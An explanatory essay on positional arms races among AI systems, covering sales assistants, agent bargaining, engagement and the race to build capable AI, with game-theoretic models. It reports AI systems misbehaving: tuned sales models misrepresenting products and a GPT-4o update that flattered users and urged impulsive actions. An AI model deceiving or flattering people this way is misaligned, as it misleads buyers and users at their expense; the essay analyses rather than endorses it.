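# Positional arms races over persuasion, negotiation and engagement in AI systems

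## What it means for AI traits to be caught in an arms race

A positional arms race is a contest in which rivals keep investing in an advantage over one another and much of their investment cancels out. The economist Robert Frank and others developed the idea for positional goods, whose value depends strongly on how they compare with what other people have. The idea also applies to AI systems. A shop that sells through a chatbot wants it to be more persuasive than its competitor's. People who let an AI agent haggle for them want it to out-negotiate the other side's agent, and the maker of a companion app wants users to stay longer than they would in a competing app.

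A trait, such as persuasiveness, is a stable feature of an AI system's behavior that training, prompting or choice of model can strengthen. When the system's owner strengthens a trait, part of the extra earnings comes at a rival's expense, and the rival can respond by strengthening the same trait. Sometimes this leaves everyone poorer, and sometimes it is ordinary competition that benefits customers.

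### Two sellers

Two online shops, A and B, sell similar goods through AI sales assistants, and each earns 50. Either shop can tune its assistant to be more persuasive. Tuning costs 5 and takes 10 in business from the other shop if that shop's assistant is untuned. If both shops tune, the assistants are evenly matched again and neither shop takes business from the other.

| | B does not tune | B tunes |
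|---|---|---|
| **A does not tune** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 40, B earns 55 |
| **A tunes** | A earns 55, B earns 40 | A earns 45, B earns 45 |

If B leaves its assistant alone, tuning lifts A from 50 to 55. If B tunes, tuning lifts A from 40 to 45. A gains 5 by tuning whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both tune. Each ends up with 45, when each would have had 50 if neither had tuned.

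Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both hold back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. It requires no malice and no mistake. Both shops can see the 45 coming, and seeing it changes nothing, because a shop that held back alone would get 40. That makes "both tune" an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. "Neither tunes" is not one, since either shop could pick up 5 by breaking ranks. (If the shops meet month after month, fear of retaliation can sometimes hold them to a restraint that would collapse in a single round.)

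The problem comes from an externality, which is a harm or benefit to others that a party ignores when making a choice. Tuning brings A 10 and costs it 5, so A's income rises by 5. But B loses 10, so the shops' joint income falls by 5. A tunes anyway because it doesn't count B's loss.

A contest is zero-sum if one party's gain exactly matches another's loss, negative-sum if it leaves everyone affected worse off in total than they would be without it, and positive-sum if it leaves them better off in total. The 10 that moves from one shop to the other is zero-sum on its own, but the cost of tuning makes the contest negative-sum, because the shops together earn 100 if neither tunes, 95 if one does and 90 if both do. Each shop tunes to gain the 10, and neither would if tuning brought in less than 5. Once both have tuned, these gains cancel out and each shop is 5 worse off than if neither had tuned.

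"All affected people" includes the buyers. Suppose the tuned assistants oversell, and misled buyers lose a total of 4 when both shops tune. The total is then 86 instead of 100, and 4 of the missing 14 is third-party harm, meaning damage that the competitors cause to people outside the contest. The table stays the same because the shops do not bear this loss. If tuning were free, both shops would end on 50, no worse off than if neither had tuned, but the buyers would still lose 4. Overselling is a realistic worry. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that when language models were trained on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, misrepresentation generally rose along with sales.

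Buyers can also gain, because an assistant that asks better questions may steer them towards things they are happier with. If that were worth 12 to buyers, the total would be 102 and the contest would be positive-sum, but the shops would face the same dilemma and each would still prefer the 50. So even when competitors are stuck in a costly race, it may be bad only for them.

Two field experiments give some idea of the size of the real effects, though each covers only part of the table. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales assistant called Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors and found that it raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no assistant (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues,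 2025) found that, on a large cross-border shopping platform, a chatbot answering questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% where shoppers had previously had no live help. Returns did not rise and customer ratings did not fall, which looks more like the good version of the example than the one with misled buyers.

Both results concern the step from 50 to 55. An experiment inside one business cannot show whether the extra sales came from a competitor or from purchases that would not otherwise have happened. It also cannot show what happens once the competitor installs the same system. Fang and colleagues themselves note that adoption across the whole industry may offset the gains by increasing competition.

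### How a trait gets strengthened

In practice, tuning covers several quite different things rather than being a switch, as it is in the example. The easiest is to change to a better model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, with no human stepping in once the bargaining began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, it randomly assigned each participant's agent to run on either Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these are not small differences.

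Prompting, which means changing the written instructions a model works from, seems not to have helped those same participants. Some told their agents to lowball and negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had named beforehand, and aggressive buyers paid no less than anyone else. With 69 volunteers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and Anthropic treats the question as open.

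A developer or a business customer can change a finished model more deeply by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. For a sales assistant, the obvious way to select them is by what succeeds with customers. Tannenbaum used 190,000 pairs of seller's messages, taken from similar points in conversations, to train Javo. Training pushed Javo towards the message that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated wish to buy, and away from the one that came before the customer stalled or left. Among visitors who chatted, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface and prompt.

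In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to bargain without using any record of past sales. The model negotiated repeatedly with AI buyers, and the researchers rewarded it for the seller's profit using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Before training, the model captured 18.4% of the margin between cost and list price in the rounds it completed without breaking the rules. Afterwards it captured 42.5%, more than any of the much larger general-purpose models in the comparison, partly by turning deals down. It sold 65% of its items, while GPT-5.4 sold 78% but captured only 31.5% of the margin. The paper suggests that general-purpose models may concede so much because their training favours cooperative conversation.

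Training on user ratings can strengthen a trait that nobody asked for. The well-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. During training, developers score a model's answers on several criteria, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the failure to too much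 focus on short-term feedback.

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Such a test might have caught the problem with the new GPT-4o, but it favored the update because the small group who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update. Four days after the release began, it was rolling the update back. OpenAI's account does not mention competitors, so the episode is evidence of how a trait can grow, but not that a race drove the growth.

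*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion and engagement are particularly well suited to these methods because interactions are short and feedback is plentiful. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. The essay concedes that what people say straight after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will believe a month later. More worryingly, it argues that a persuasive system can emerge without anyone wanting one, because training on naive customer feedback tends to produce a system that tells people what they want to hear.

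Users make some of these choices, and a shop counts as a user here. It picks the model and writes the prompt, and with some money and skill it can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Only the developer decides what the underlying training rewards, how heavily ratings count, and which candidate version is released. People who click thumbs-up are somewhere in between, because each click approves one answer, but the developer's training uses millions of them to shape the model's personality.

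The division also affects the arithmetic. Developers compete for the shops' business, and one developer may sell the same upgrade to both shops. If part of the 5 that each shop pays is the developer's profit, that part is transferred, not wasted. The example assumes that the whole 5 is spent on computing, labour and other resources that could have been useful elsewhere.

### The race to build the most capable AI

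"AI arms race" usually refers to the race among companies or states to build the most capable AI first, rather than to competition over AI traits. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic model of that race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

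If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, cutting its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. With *n* teams, the same cut adds ε/*n* of risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

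This race is also positional. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side cuts its effort on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to the bare minimum. The competitors are close together. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei had already called for a slowdown in a September essay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

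The race over traits differs from the race in Armstrong et al.'s model mostly in its prize and the damage it does. In their model, the race has a finishing line, and the danger is that whoever crosses it causes an accident. Shops that compete through sales assistants are instead competing for a share of customers every month, and everyone can lose even when the assistants work exactly as intended.

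The two races are connected, since Opus out-bargained Haiku largely by being the stronger model. But they are more separate than one might expect. Liu and colleagues' best-performing seller was a tuned model with 30 billion parameters, and it beat general models with a trillion or more. Javo started from an open-weight model of about the same size. A pause in training the largest models would barely affect this kind of tuning.

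### Who loses when a rival gains

Persuasion, negotiation and engagement all fit the two-seller pattern loosely, and they differ in who stands on the losing side.

In persuasion, one competitor gains on another by changing what a third party believes. Shops compete for buyers, as campaigns compete for voters, and the loser's losses may matter less than what the audience comes to believe. Two persuasive assistants arguing for different products might inform a buyer better than two less persuasive ones. They might also cancel each other out at some expense, or both mislead the buyer.

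In a price negotiation, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, and no outsider need be involved. In Anthropic's market, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The buyer's upgrade apparently undid much of the seller's advantage, as would happen in an arms race. But an arms race also requires the losing side to notice, and these participants mostly did not. They rated the deals that Opus and Haiku had struck for them as equally fair. People who cannot tell that they are losing have little reason to upgrade, in which case money passes from one side to the other unnoticed, without an arms race. Bargaining can also increase the total value that buyers and sellers share. As the seller trained by Liu and colleagues became more profitable, the share of its sold items that went to the buyer who valued them most also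 rose, from 54% to 69%.

Engagement, the time and attention that people give a service, is limited in a way that sales are not, because a day has only 24 hours. An app that gains another half hour of a user's day takes it from other apps, or from sleep, work and friends. Rival apps can be redesigned to win the time back, but sleep can't. Companies are competing for users, who are also the people most likely to be harmed. Users' approval in the moment doesn't reliably show whether they are being harmed. For example, the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release liked it.

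## Positional goods and the harm of being outdone

A shop can lose money when a rival's AI sales assistant improves, even if its own assistant is as good as before. Economists developed a theory of such losses long before chatbots, mostly by thinking about houses, schools and jobs. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In what he called the material economy, rising productivity can keep increasing the supply of goods. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or get worse with crowding (quoted by his son Donald Hirsch in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*). *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 review in The Harvard Crimson, illustrates the problem with a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe to see better. Soon the whole crowd is on tiptoe,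 the man's calves are sore and nobody is happier.

Hirsch defines positional goods by scarcity, while Robert Frank's *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008) defines them by comparison with other goods in the same category. Frank's definition is the one that works for AI traits, because persuasiveness isn't scarce. Developers can make more of it, just as builders can put up another big house, but whether a house counts as big depends on the other houses on the street. Frank has not always kept the two ideas separate. David Henderson, an economist writing for the Cato Institute in 2007, correctly pointed out that Frank had also described positional goods as "things in fixed supply", although houses and cars, two of his regular examples, are not.

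### House size and vacation time

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank asks readers to choose between two worlds. In one, you live in a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the other, you have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. He then offers a similar choice about vacation, in which you can have four weeks while others have six, or two weeks while others have one. Most people choose the four weeks, even though everyone else would have more.

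People will give up 1,000 square feet of housing to be ahead of others, but they won't give up two weeks of vacation to be ahead. Frank calls housing positional and vacation time nonpositional, though he means this as a difference of degree. Safety is even less positional. In *Robert Frank's Reply*, part of a 2010 exchange with the economist David Friedman, Frank offered a choice between a 2 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying at work when other workers face 1 in 10,000, and a 5 in 10,000 risk when others face 10 in 10,000. He reports that almost everyone picks the lower risk.

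Survey results broadly support his view. The economist Robin Hanson summarized four surveys in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Respondents treated cars, houses and physical attractiveness as more positional than vacations, insurance or safety. One of the studies found that vacations and insurance were also considerably positional, so there may be few purely nonpositional goods. The surveys asked hypothetical questions, and people may choose differently in real life.

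An arms race requires relative position to matter more for some goods than for others, and Frank explains why with the example of military spending. A country that consumes less than its rival may suffer some hurt pride, but a country with fewer weapons may lose its independence. Each country therefore moves money from consumption to weapons, and neither ends up safer. If relative consumption mattered as much as relative armament, falling behind in consumption would cancel the advantage of getting ahead in weapons, and neither country would have a reason to shift its spending.

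The same reasoning applies to a shop dividing its budget between a more persuasive assistant and better stock. If both were equally effective at taking customers from its rival, moving money into persuasion would bring the shop no net advantage. The shop overspends on persuasion when persuasion takes customers more effectively. It can also keep the money as profit, which corresponds to vacation time in Frank's example of homeowners because its value to the owner doesn't depend on what the rival earns. Frank predicts too much housing and too little leisure, a result he first demonstrated formally in 1985. For the shops, the prediction is too much tuning of assistants for persuasion and too little of anything that doesn't help them get ahead.

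### Envy and rewards that depend on rank

People might care about rank because being behind feels bad, or because rank determines who gets something else they want. The economist Steven Landsburg complained that Frank switched between these explanations. In a review that Alex Tabarrok quotes, Landsburg called them "distinct hypotheses, with distinct implications", though he thought there was probably some truth in each.

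Frank believes that people have an evolved concern with rank, but his better examples do not depend on it. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004), a lecture paper, describes a job candidate who needs a good suit because looking good means looking better than the other candidates. Parents who care nothing about the size of their house may still have to match their neighbours' spending, because the better schools are in the more expensive districts. A driver in a 2,500-pound Honda Civic has a practical reason to mind other people's 7,500-pound Ford Excursions, because by Frank's figures being hit by one raises the odds of dying in a collision roughly fivefold. All three would have a reason to keep up even without envy, and Frank writes that positional arms races stem "less from envy" than from rewards that depend on relative consumption.

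This is the version that fits firms and AI agents. A shop can lose customers to a competitor without resenting it, and a bargaining agent can get a worse price whether or not it has feelings about the other agent. The people Haiku represented in Anthropic's market lost money without feeling outdone.

It also avoids a dispute about happiness. Frank relies partly on surveys, such as those from Japan, where income per person rose many times over from 1960 while reported happiness hardly changed. In *Assume the Positional*, the most wide-ranging critique of his work, Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein (2006) call the use of such comparisons over time shaky. They may well be right, but a shop's losses appear in its accounts whether or not the surveys are reliable.

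Frank's account of how concern with rank evolved may also apply to AI products. He argues that natural selection favours a trait less for the absolute resources it brings than for the advantage it gives over others. Customers choosing between AI systems exert a similar pressure. If they pick the assistant that flatters them slightly more than its competitors do, that assistant spreads, even if nobody at the company intended to compete on flattery.

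David Friedman, a libertarian, raises a harder objection. Frank had argued that high rank secures the best health care because resources are finite. Friedman answered in *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* that they are "finite but not fixed". If everyone gets richer, a society can train more doctors, and a patient who falls behind in relative income may still get better care than before. Friedman thinks rank clearly decides access only where supply is fixed, as in the competition for mates.

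For AI systems, this means asking what the rivals are competing for. The sum at stake in a haggle over price is fixed, and so are the hours in a day when systems compete for attention. The number of things shoppers buy can grow, but the number of people looking for a new kettle this week is more or less fixed, and growth in kettle sales over the next decade doesn't help a shop that loses most of those customers now.

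Another critic, writing for the Mises Institute, distinguishes wanting to keep up from wanting to get ahead. People who only want to match their neighbours stop once they have, so no race follows. That may well describe many homeowners, but it describes shops less well, because a shop that has caught up with its competitors can usually earn more by getting ahead of them.

### A simple model

Suppose several identical firms each choose an amount *x* of some trait to build into their AI systems. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates from any market. Each firm's payoff, measured against a world in which no firm has the trait, is

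payoff = *a*·*x* + *b*·(*x* − average of others) − (*c*/2)·*x*²

Here *a* is what a firm earns from each unit of the trait regardless of what its rivals do, for example from people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The firm also earns *b* from each unit of lead over its rivals, and *c* sets how quickly costs rise. The two shops that could each take 10 from the other by tuning fit the formula with *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, except that they had only two options, tuning at a cost of 5 or not tuning.

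One more unit brings a firm *a* + *b* and costs it *c*·*x*. The firm keeps adding until the two are equal, at *x* = (*a* + *b*)/*c*. Its rivals do the same, so nobody ends up ahead and the *b* term is zero for everyone. If the firms chose together, they would ignore *b* and stop at *a*/*c*.

To find out what each firm is left with, put its own choice into the formula. The trait earns *a*(*a* + *b*)/*c* and costs (*a* + *b*)²/(2*c*), which leaves

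(*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*)/(2*c*)

This is negative exactly when *b* is greater than *a*, meaning that a lead over rivals brings more benefit than the trait does by itself.

| | *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount each firm chooses | 3 | 3 |
| Best amount for the firms together | 2 | 1 |
| Payoff to each firm at the best amount | 2 | 0.5 |
| Payoff to each firm at the amount it chooses | 1.5 | −1.5 |

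With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the firms invest somewhat too much but are still better off than if the trait had never existed. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, they would all be better off without it. Every firm builds exactly 3 units in both markets, so an observer who knew only how much firms were investing could not tell the markets apart. A firm couldn't tell from its own experiments either, because an extra unit brings in *a* + *b* = 3 in both markets if its rivals don't change how much they build.

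A firm also can't escape this outcome by holding back. If one firm in the bad market drops the trait while its rivals stay at 3, it saves all its costs but is 3 units behind, so its payoff is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6.

So far the model has left out everyone except the firms. Suppose each unit of the trait also does harm *h* to outsiders, such as buyers who end up with something they didn't want. The total for each firm and the outsiders it affects is then

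(*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b* − 2*h*)/(2*c*)

and it turns negative when *b* + 2*h* exceeds *a*. The 2 is there because a firm keeps on average only (*a* − *b*)/2 per unit after costs, and that is what has to cover the harm. Take the milder market, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and let *h* be 0.75. Each firm still makes 1.5 and has little to complain about. But its 3 units cost outsiders 2.25, so the total is −0.75. A market can be negative-sum while every competitor in it is doing well.

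If outsiders benefit, *h* is negative and the conclusion can reverse. In the market where each firm loses 1.5, suppose each unit is worth 2 to customers, so *h* = −2. Three units are worth 6 to them, and subtracting the loss of 1.5 leaves a total of 4.5. The 3 units the firms choose are now also the best amount for everyone together, because customers gain exactly as much from each extra unit as rivals lose. Ordinary competition works roughly like this, and an agreement among the firms to hold back to 1 unit would make them richer at their customers' expense.

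The model assumes that firms are identical and that the hundredth unit of a lead is worth as much as the first, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. But it separates two complaints that people tend to conflate. Firms build too much of the trait if *b* is above zero and outsiders are unaffected, but much stronger conditions are needed for everyone to be worse off than if the trait had never existed.

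### Frank's case for restraint, and his critics

Frank argues that some goods are more positional than others, that buying them does real harm to other people, and that collective restraint is legitimate because those people can't settle the matter privately. He compares such restraint to arms control and favours a tax. Kashdan and Klein accept that positional goods are scarce but dispute most of what he concludes from this. They argue that various mechanisms already limit the waste, doubt that leisure and government activity are much less positional than the things Frank wants to tax, and place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes coercion.

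Frank argues that the harm is a public concern by using a test from the libertarian tradition, John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He says positional spending often meets this condition, but that meeting it isn't enough to justify a restriction, because restrictions do harm too. In his example, some people in a town would pay $1,000 in total to wear purple shirts and others would pay $2,000 not to see them. Frank doesn't think those sums alone justify a ban, because the freedom to choose one's clothes has a general value and people who dislike purple may get used to it. Parents can't get used to a worse school in the same way, so he gives tangible harms much more weight than hurt feelings.

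Mill made an exception, though, that causes trouble for this argument. In *On Liberty* he wrote that people who lose out in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination have no claim to protection, and that society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. On that view, a shop that loses customers to a more persuasive but honest assistant has no grounds for complaint, but misled buyers do. Frank's best answer is that winners could want a limit too, so he isn't asking anyone to protect losers from them. When every candidate for a job buys an expensive suit, each has the same chance of getting it as before and less money. *Frankly Dumb* (2008), a post on the blog Mungowitz End, replies that interviewers also learn something about who will do the job well from who dresses well and arrives on time. If so, a limit that suited every candidate could still deprive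 employers of useful information.

Friedman attacked the claim that people can't deal with positional harm privately. He argued that comparisons are mostly local and that local markets can put a price on them. For example, a developer who builds large and small houses side by side can charge more for the large ones, whose owners enjoy the comparison, but has to charge less for the small ones. Frank had made a similar argument about pay within firms, where the most productive workers in effect pay their colleagues for being ranked below them. He replied that people can change employers far more easily than they can leave a society. In a second reply, *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to*, Frank added that spending by the rich affects poorer families indirectly, through an expenditure cascade that raises the price of getting into a good school. In *Frank Folds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson read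 this as Frank giving up on status as a reason for redistribution.

I think Friedman's point applies more strongly to AI traits when the competitors share a venue with a single owner. An online marketplace that takes a commission from two shops resembles his developer. If the shops waste money trying to outdo each other's assistants, the marketplace loses some of what it could have charged them, so it has a reason to set limits. If the shops sell through separate websites, no shared owner has that reason.

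Frank came under the most pressure over schooling. He had called a good school "an inescapably relative concept". Friedman replied that if this were the whole truth, governments could halve every school's budget and leave all students as well placed as before. They should also tax education, since each family's spending would harm other families. Frank answered that he had never denied the value of absolute quality. A better-educated population is more productive, he said, and candidates also need an education that compares well with others' because employers use credentials to screen applicants. That position is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether to tax or subsidize schooling, and Friedman noted in *Following Arguments Where They Lead* that Frank had never answered that question.

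In the model, schooling brings a student some return regardless of what others do (*a*), gives some students an advantage over others (*b*), and may benefit people outside the competition (a negative *h*). Families buy too little schooling if the benefit to outsiders is greater than *b*, and too much if it is smaller. Showing that a good is positional establishes only that *b* is above zero. Judging whether people buy too much or too little of it also requires an estimate of the benefit to outsiders.

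Hanson accepted Frank's basic idea, but in *Against Makeup?* on Overcoming Bias he asked whether people like Frank would apply it to every good that the survey evidence showed to be positional. Sport and education seem to be at least as positional as income, yet governments subsidize both. Physical beauty is among the most positional goods of all, so he asked whether makeup should be severely taxed. In the survey results given in Offsetting Behaviour's *Positional goods* (2009), 57% of respondents treated hours spent studying for a test as positional, compared with 48% for a rise in income from $200,000 to $400,000.

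Frank can reply that studying has benefits that a mansion lacks, and Hanson anticipates that reply. Hanson's challenge is still useful to anyone worried about AI. A company that makes its assistant faster or more accurate takes customers from its rivals, just as it would by making the assistant more flattering. If the loss to rivals were enough reason to object to flattery, it would be enough reason to object to accuracy too. The case against flattery therefore has to rest on its effect on users, or on how little it is worth apart from the competitive advantage it gives.

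Offsetting Behaviour warns that people who can't compete for status through income may compete through something less productive, whereas the pursuit of income at least creates wealth. Similarly, shops that agreed to stop tuning their assistants might spend the money on more advertising.

James McClure and Dwight Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, base another argument on growth, pointing out that luxuries often become necessities. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1909, when few people who weren't wealthy bought one. By 1924 it cost about $260, and nearly half of American households had one. Rich buyers who may only have wanted to show off had helped pay for the development of a cheap car. Kashdan and Klein raised a similar objection in 2006, and Frank replied, in a passage McClure and Lee quote, that a consumption tax would move spending towards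 investment, where innovation also happens. McClure and Lee think this wrongly separates innovation in consumer goods from innovation in investment goods, because producers of equipment learn from what consumers buy.

Nobody has tried Frank's tax, so there is no direct evidence on who is right about it. The growth argument looks strong for general AI capabilities, since a firm that pays for the best model to get an edge helps fund systems that others will later use cheaply. The argument is much weaker for an assistant trained on one shop's record of which sales pitches worked.

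### Some hard cases

Spell-checking shows how a positional advantage can disappear harmlessly. An applicant whose letter has no mistakes stands out only while other people's letters have some. Once everyone uses a spell-checker, the applicant loses that advantage and employers lose a small clue about who is careful. But the letters are easier to read, and that benefit remains even when everyone's spelling is correct. Applicants also have little reason to keep competing over spelling, because it can't be improved once it is correct.

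Whether relative quality matters in translation depends more on the user. Applied to AI translators, Frank's choice is between one that gets 95% of sentences right while other people's get 99%, and one that gets 90% right while others' get 80%. Someone reading the leaflet in a box of medicine should take the 95%. An exporter competing for foreign customers might do better with the 90%. Even then, the customers can read offers they couldn't read before, and this may help them more than the lost orders hurt the exporter's rivals.

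The same AI lawyer can be almost wholly positional or hardly positional, depending on what people use it for. When it drafts a will, the client gains whether or not the neighbours have good wills. When two companies are in court over who must pay $100,000, every dollar one side wins comes from the other, and equally good AI lawyers on both sides may leave the expected result unchanged. They may also help the judge get the law right, which benefits people outside the case. Developers sell the same legal skill for all these uses, which makes it harder to limit the wasteful ones.

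An assistant that explains products well is the hardest of these cases. Suppose it tells a light sleeper that its shop's kettle is quieter than most, and she buys it instead of a rival's noisier one. The rival loses a sale, but she gets a kettle that suits her better, as competition is meant to ensure. Now suppose the rival's kettle was just as quiet, but its assistant explained this less well. The rival still loses the sale, but she gains almost nothing. The winning shop's figures are identical in both cases. Steady return rates, such as Fang and colleagues found, don't distinguish them either, because a customer who keeps her kettle might have been equally happy with the other one. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to find out how well the other kettle would have suited her.

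## How much a contest wastes when AI makes effort cheap

In the example of the two shops, each could only tune its assistant or leave it alone. Most competitors can also choose how hard to try, and AI lets them do far more for the same money. A sales message or a job application that took an hour may now take a minute. This may not reduce waste, because competitors can respond by sending more of them. In the best-known model of a contest, they send so many more that they save nothing.

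### The Tullock contest

In a model the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, several contestants compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If effort means messages to a customer, a company that sends 30 messages while its rival sends 10 has a 75% chance of winning the customer. The loser doesn't get back the money it spent on messages.

Call the prize *V* and the cost of each unit of effort *k*. A contestant that puts in *x*, while the others put in *Y* between them, can expect a profit of

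*V*·*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *k*·*x*

A little more effort raises the chance of winning by *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² per unit. The contestant keeps adding effort until that gain, multiplied by the prize, only just covers the cost:

*V*·*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = *k*

If there are *N* identical contestants, they all choose the same *x*, so *Y* is (*N* − 1)·*x* and the total effort is *N*·*x*. Putting these into the equation gives

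*x* = *V*·(*N* − 1)/(*N*²·*k*)

Each contestant spends *k* times this amount, which is *V*·(*N* − 1)/*N*². All *N* of them together spend

*V*·(*N* − 1)/*N*

With *N* contestants, the waste ratio, meaning the share of the prize's value that they use up in competing for it, is (*N* − 1)/*N*. That is 50% with two contestants, 80% with five and 90% with ten. The unit cost of effort cancels out, so the ratio stays the same when AI lowers that cost.

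Suppose two companies compete for a customer worth 100, and AI cuts the cost of a message from 1 to 0.1.

| | Message costs 1 | Message costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from each company | 25 | 250 |
| Spending by each company | 25 | 25 |
| Total spending | 50 | 50 |
| Messages the customer receives | 50 | 500 |

When both companies are sending 25 messages, one more is worth about 1 to the sender. It used to cost 1 as well, so there was no point in sending it. Once a message costs 0.1, each company has a reason to keep adding messages until another is worth only 0.1, which happens when both are sending 250.

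The companies are no better or worse off than before, but the customer now gets ten times as many messages. If the time spent reading each one is worth 0.1, the customer's loss rises from 5 to 50, and the contest uses up 100 in total, as much as the prize is worth. This assumes that the customer reads every message and learns nothing useful from them. Real customers would start ignoring messages, which saves them time but means they may miss one they wanted.

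The result also depends on the hundredth message costing as much as the first, which is a poor description of people because they get tired. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the waste ratio as (1/*γ*)·(*N* − 1)/*N* when cost rises with effort raised to the power *γ*. With *N* = 2 contestants and *γ* = 2, 25% of the prize is wasted. Reducing the cost of all effort by the same proportion still doesn't change this figure. But software doesn't get tired, so AI may also bring *γ* down from 2 towards 1, which would raise the waste towards 50%.

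Cheaper effort does save contestants money if a limit stops them from using more of it. If a platform let each company send no more than 25 messages, cutting the cost of a message from 1 to 0.1 would reduce total spending from 50 to 5.

### When only one side has the better AI

So far both companies have had the same costs. Now suppose one pays 1 per message while the other, which has better AI, pays 0.25. In a two-sided Tullock contest, the two sides' efforts are in inverse proportion to their unit costs, so the company with the cheaper messages sends four times as many and wins 80% of the time.

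| | Both pay 1 | A pays 1, B pays 0.25 | Both pay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from A and B | 25 and 25 | 16 and 64 | 100 and 100 |
| Chance of winning, A and B | 50% and 50% | 20% and 80% | 50% and 50% |
| Total spending | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Expected profit, A and B | 25 and 25 | 4 and 64 | 25 and 25 |

Total spending falls to 32 because A is unlikely to win and cuts back, so B can stay ahead without spending much. Giving A the same AI would make the contest fair again and raise spending back to 50. Waste and inequality can therefore move in opposite directions, and anyone who judged this market only by total spending would prefer the version in which A almost always loses.

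The table leaves out the price of the better AI. B gains 39 by getting it first, and A then gains 21 by catching up. If the upgrade costs 20, both companies buy it and each ends up with a profit of 5, compared with 25 if neither had bought it. The companies face the same dilemma as the two shops, but they now waste money on the upgrade as well as on the messages.

An advantage can also reduce effort in a contest that continues over many rounds. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two players who fight a series of battles for one prize. In a tug-of-war, where a player wins by getting a certain number of battles ahead, the player who falls behind becomes discouraged and the leader can relax. Total effort stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however large a lead the rules require. But if the prize goes to the first player to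 win a certain number of battles in a row, one defeat wipes out any lead, so both players keep fighting. As the required number of wins grows, their total effort approaches the full value of the prize.

Deng and colleagues suggest that competition over emerging technologies can be wasteful because outside changes keep unseating the leader. This may be true of AI sales assistants. A company with the best assistant in spring can lose its lead when a rival adopts a model released in summer, so neither has much reason to give up or relax.

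### Effort that shows who is able

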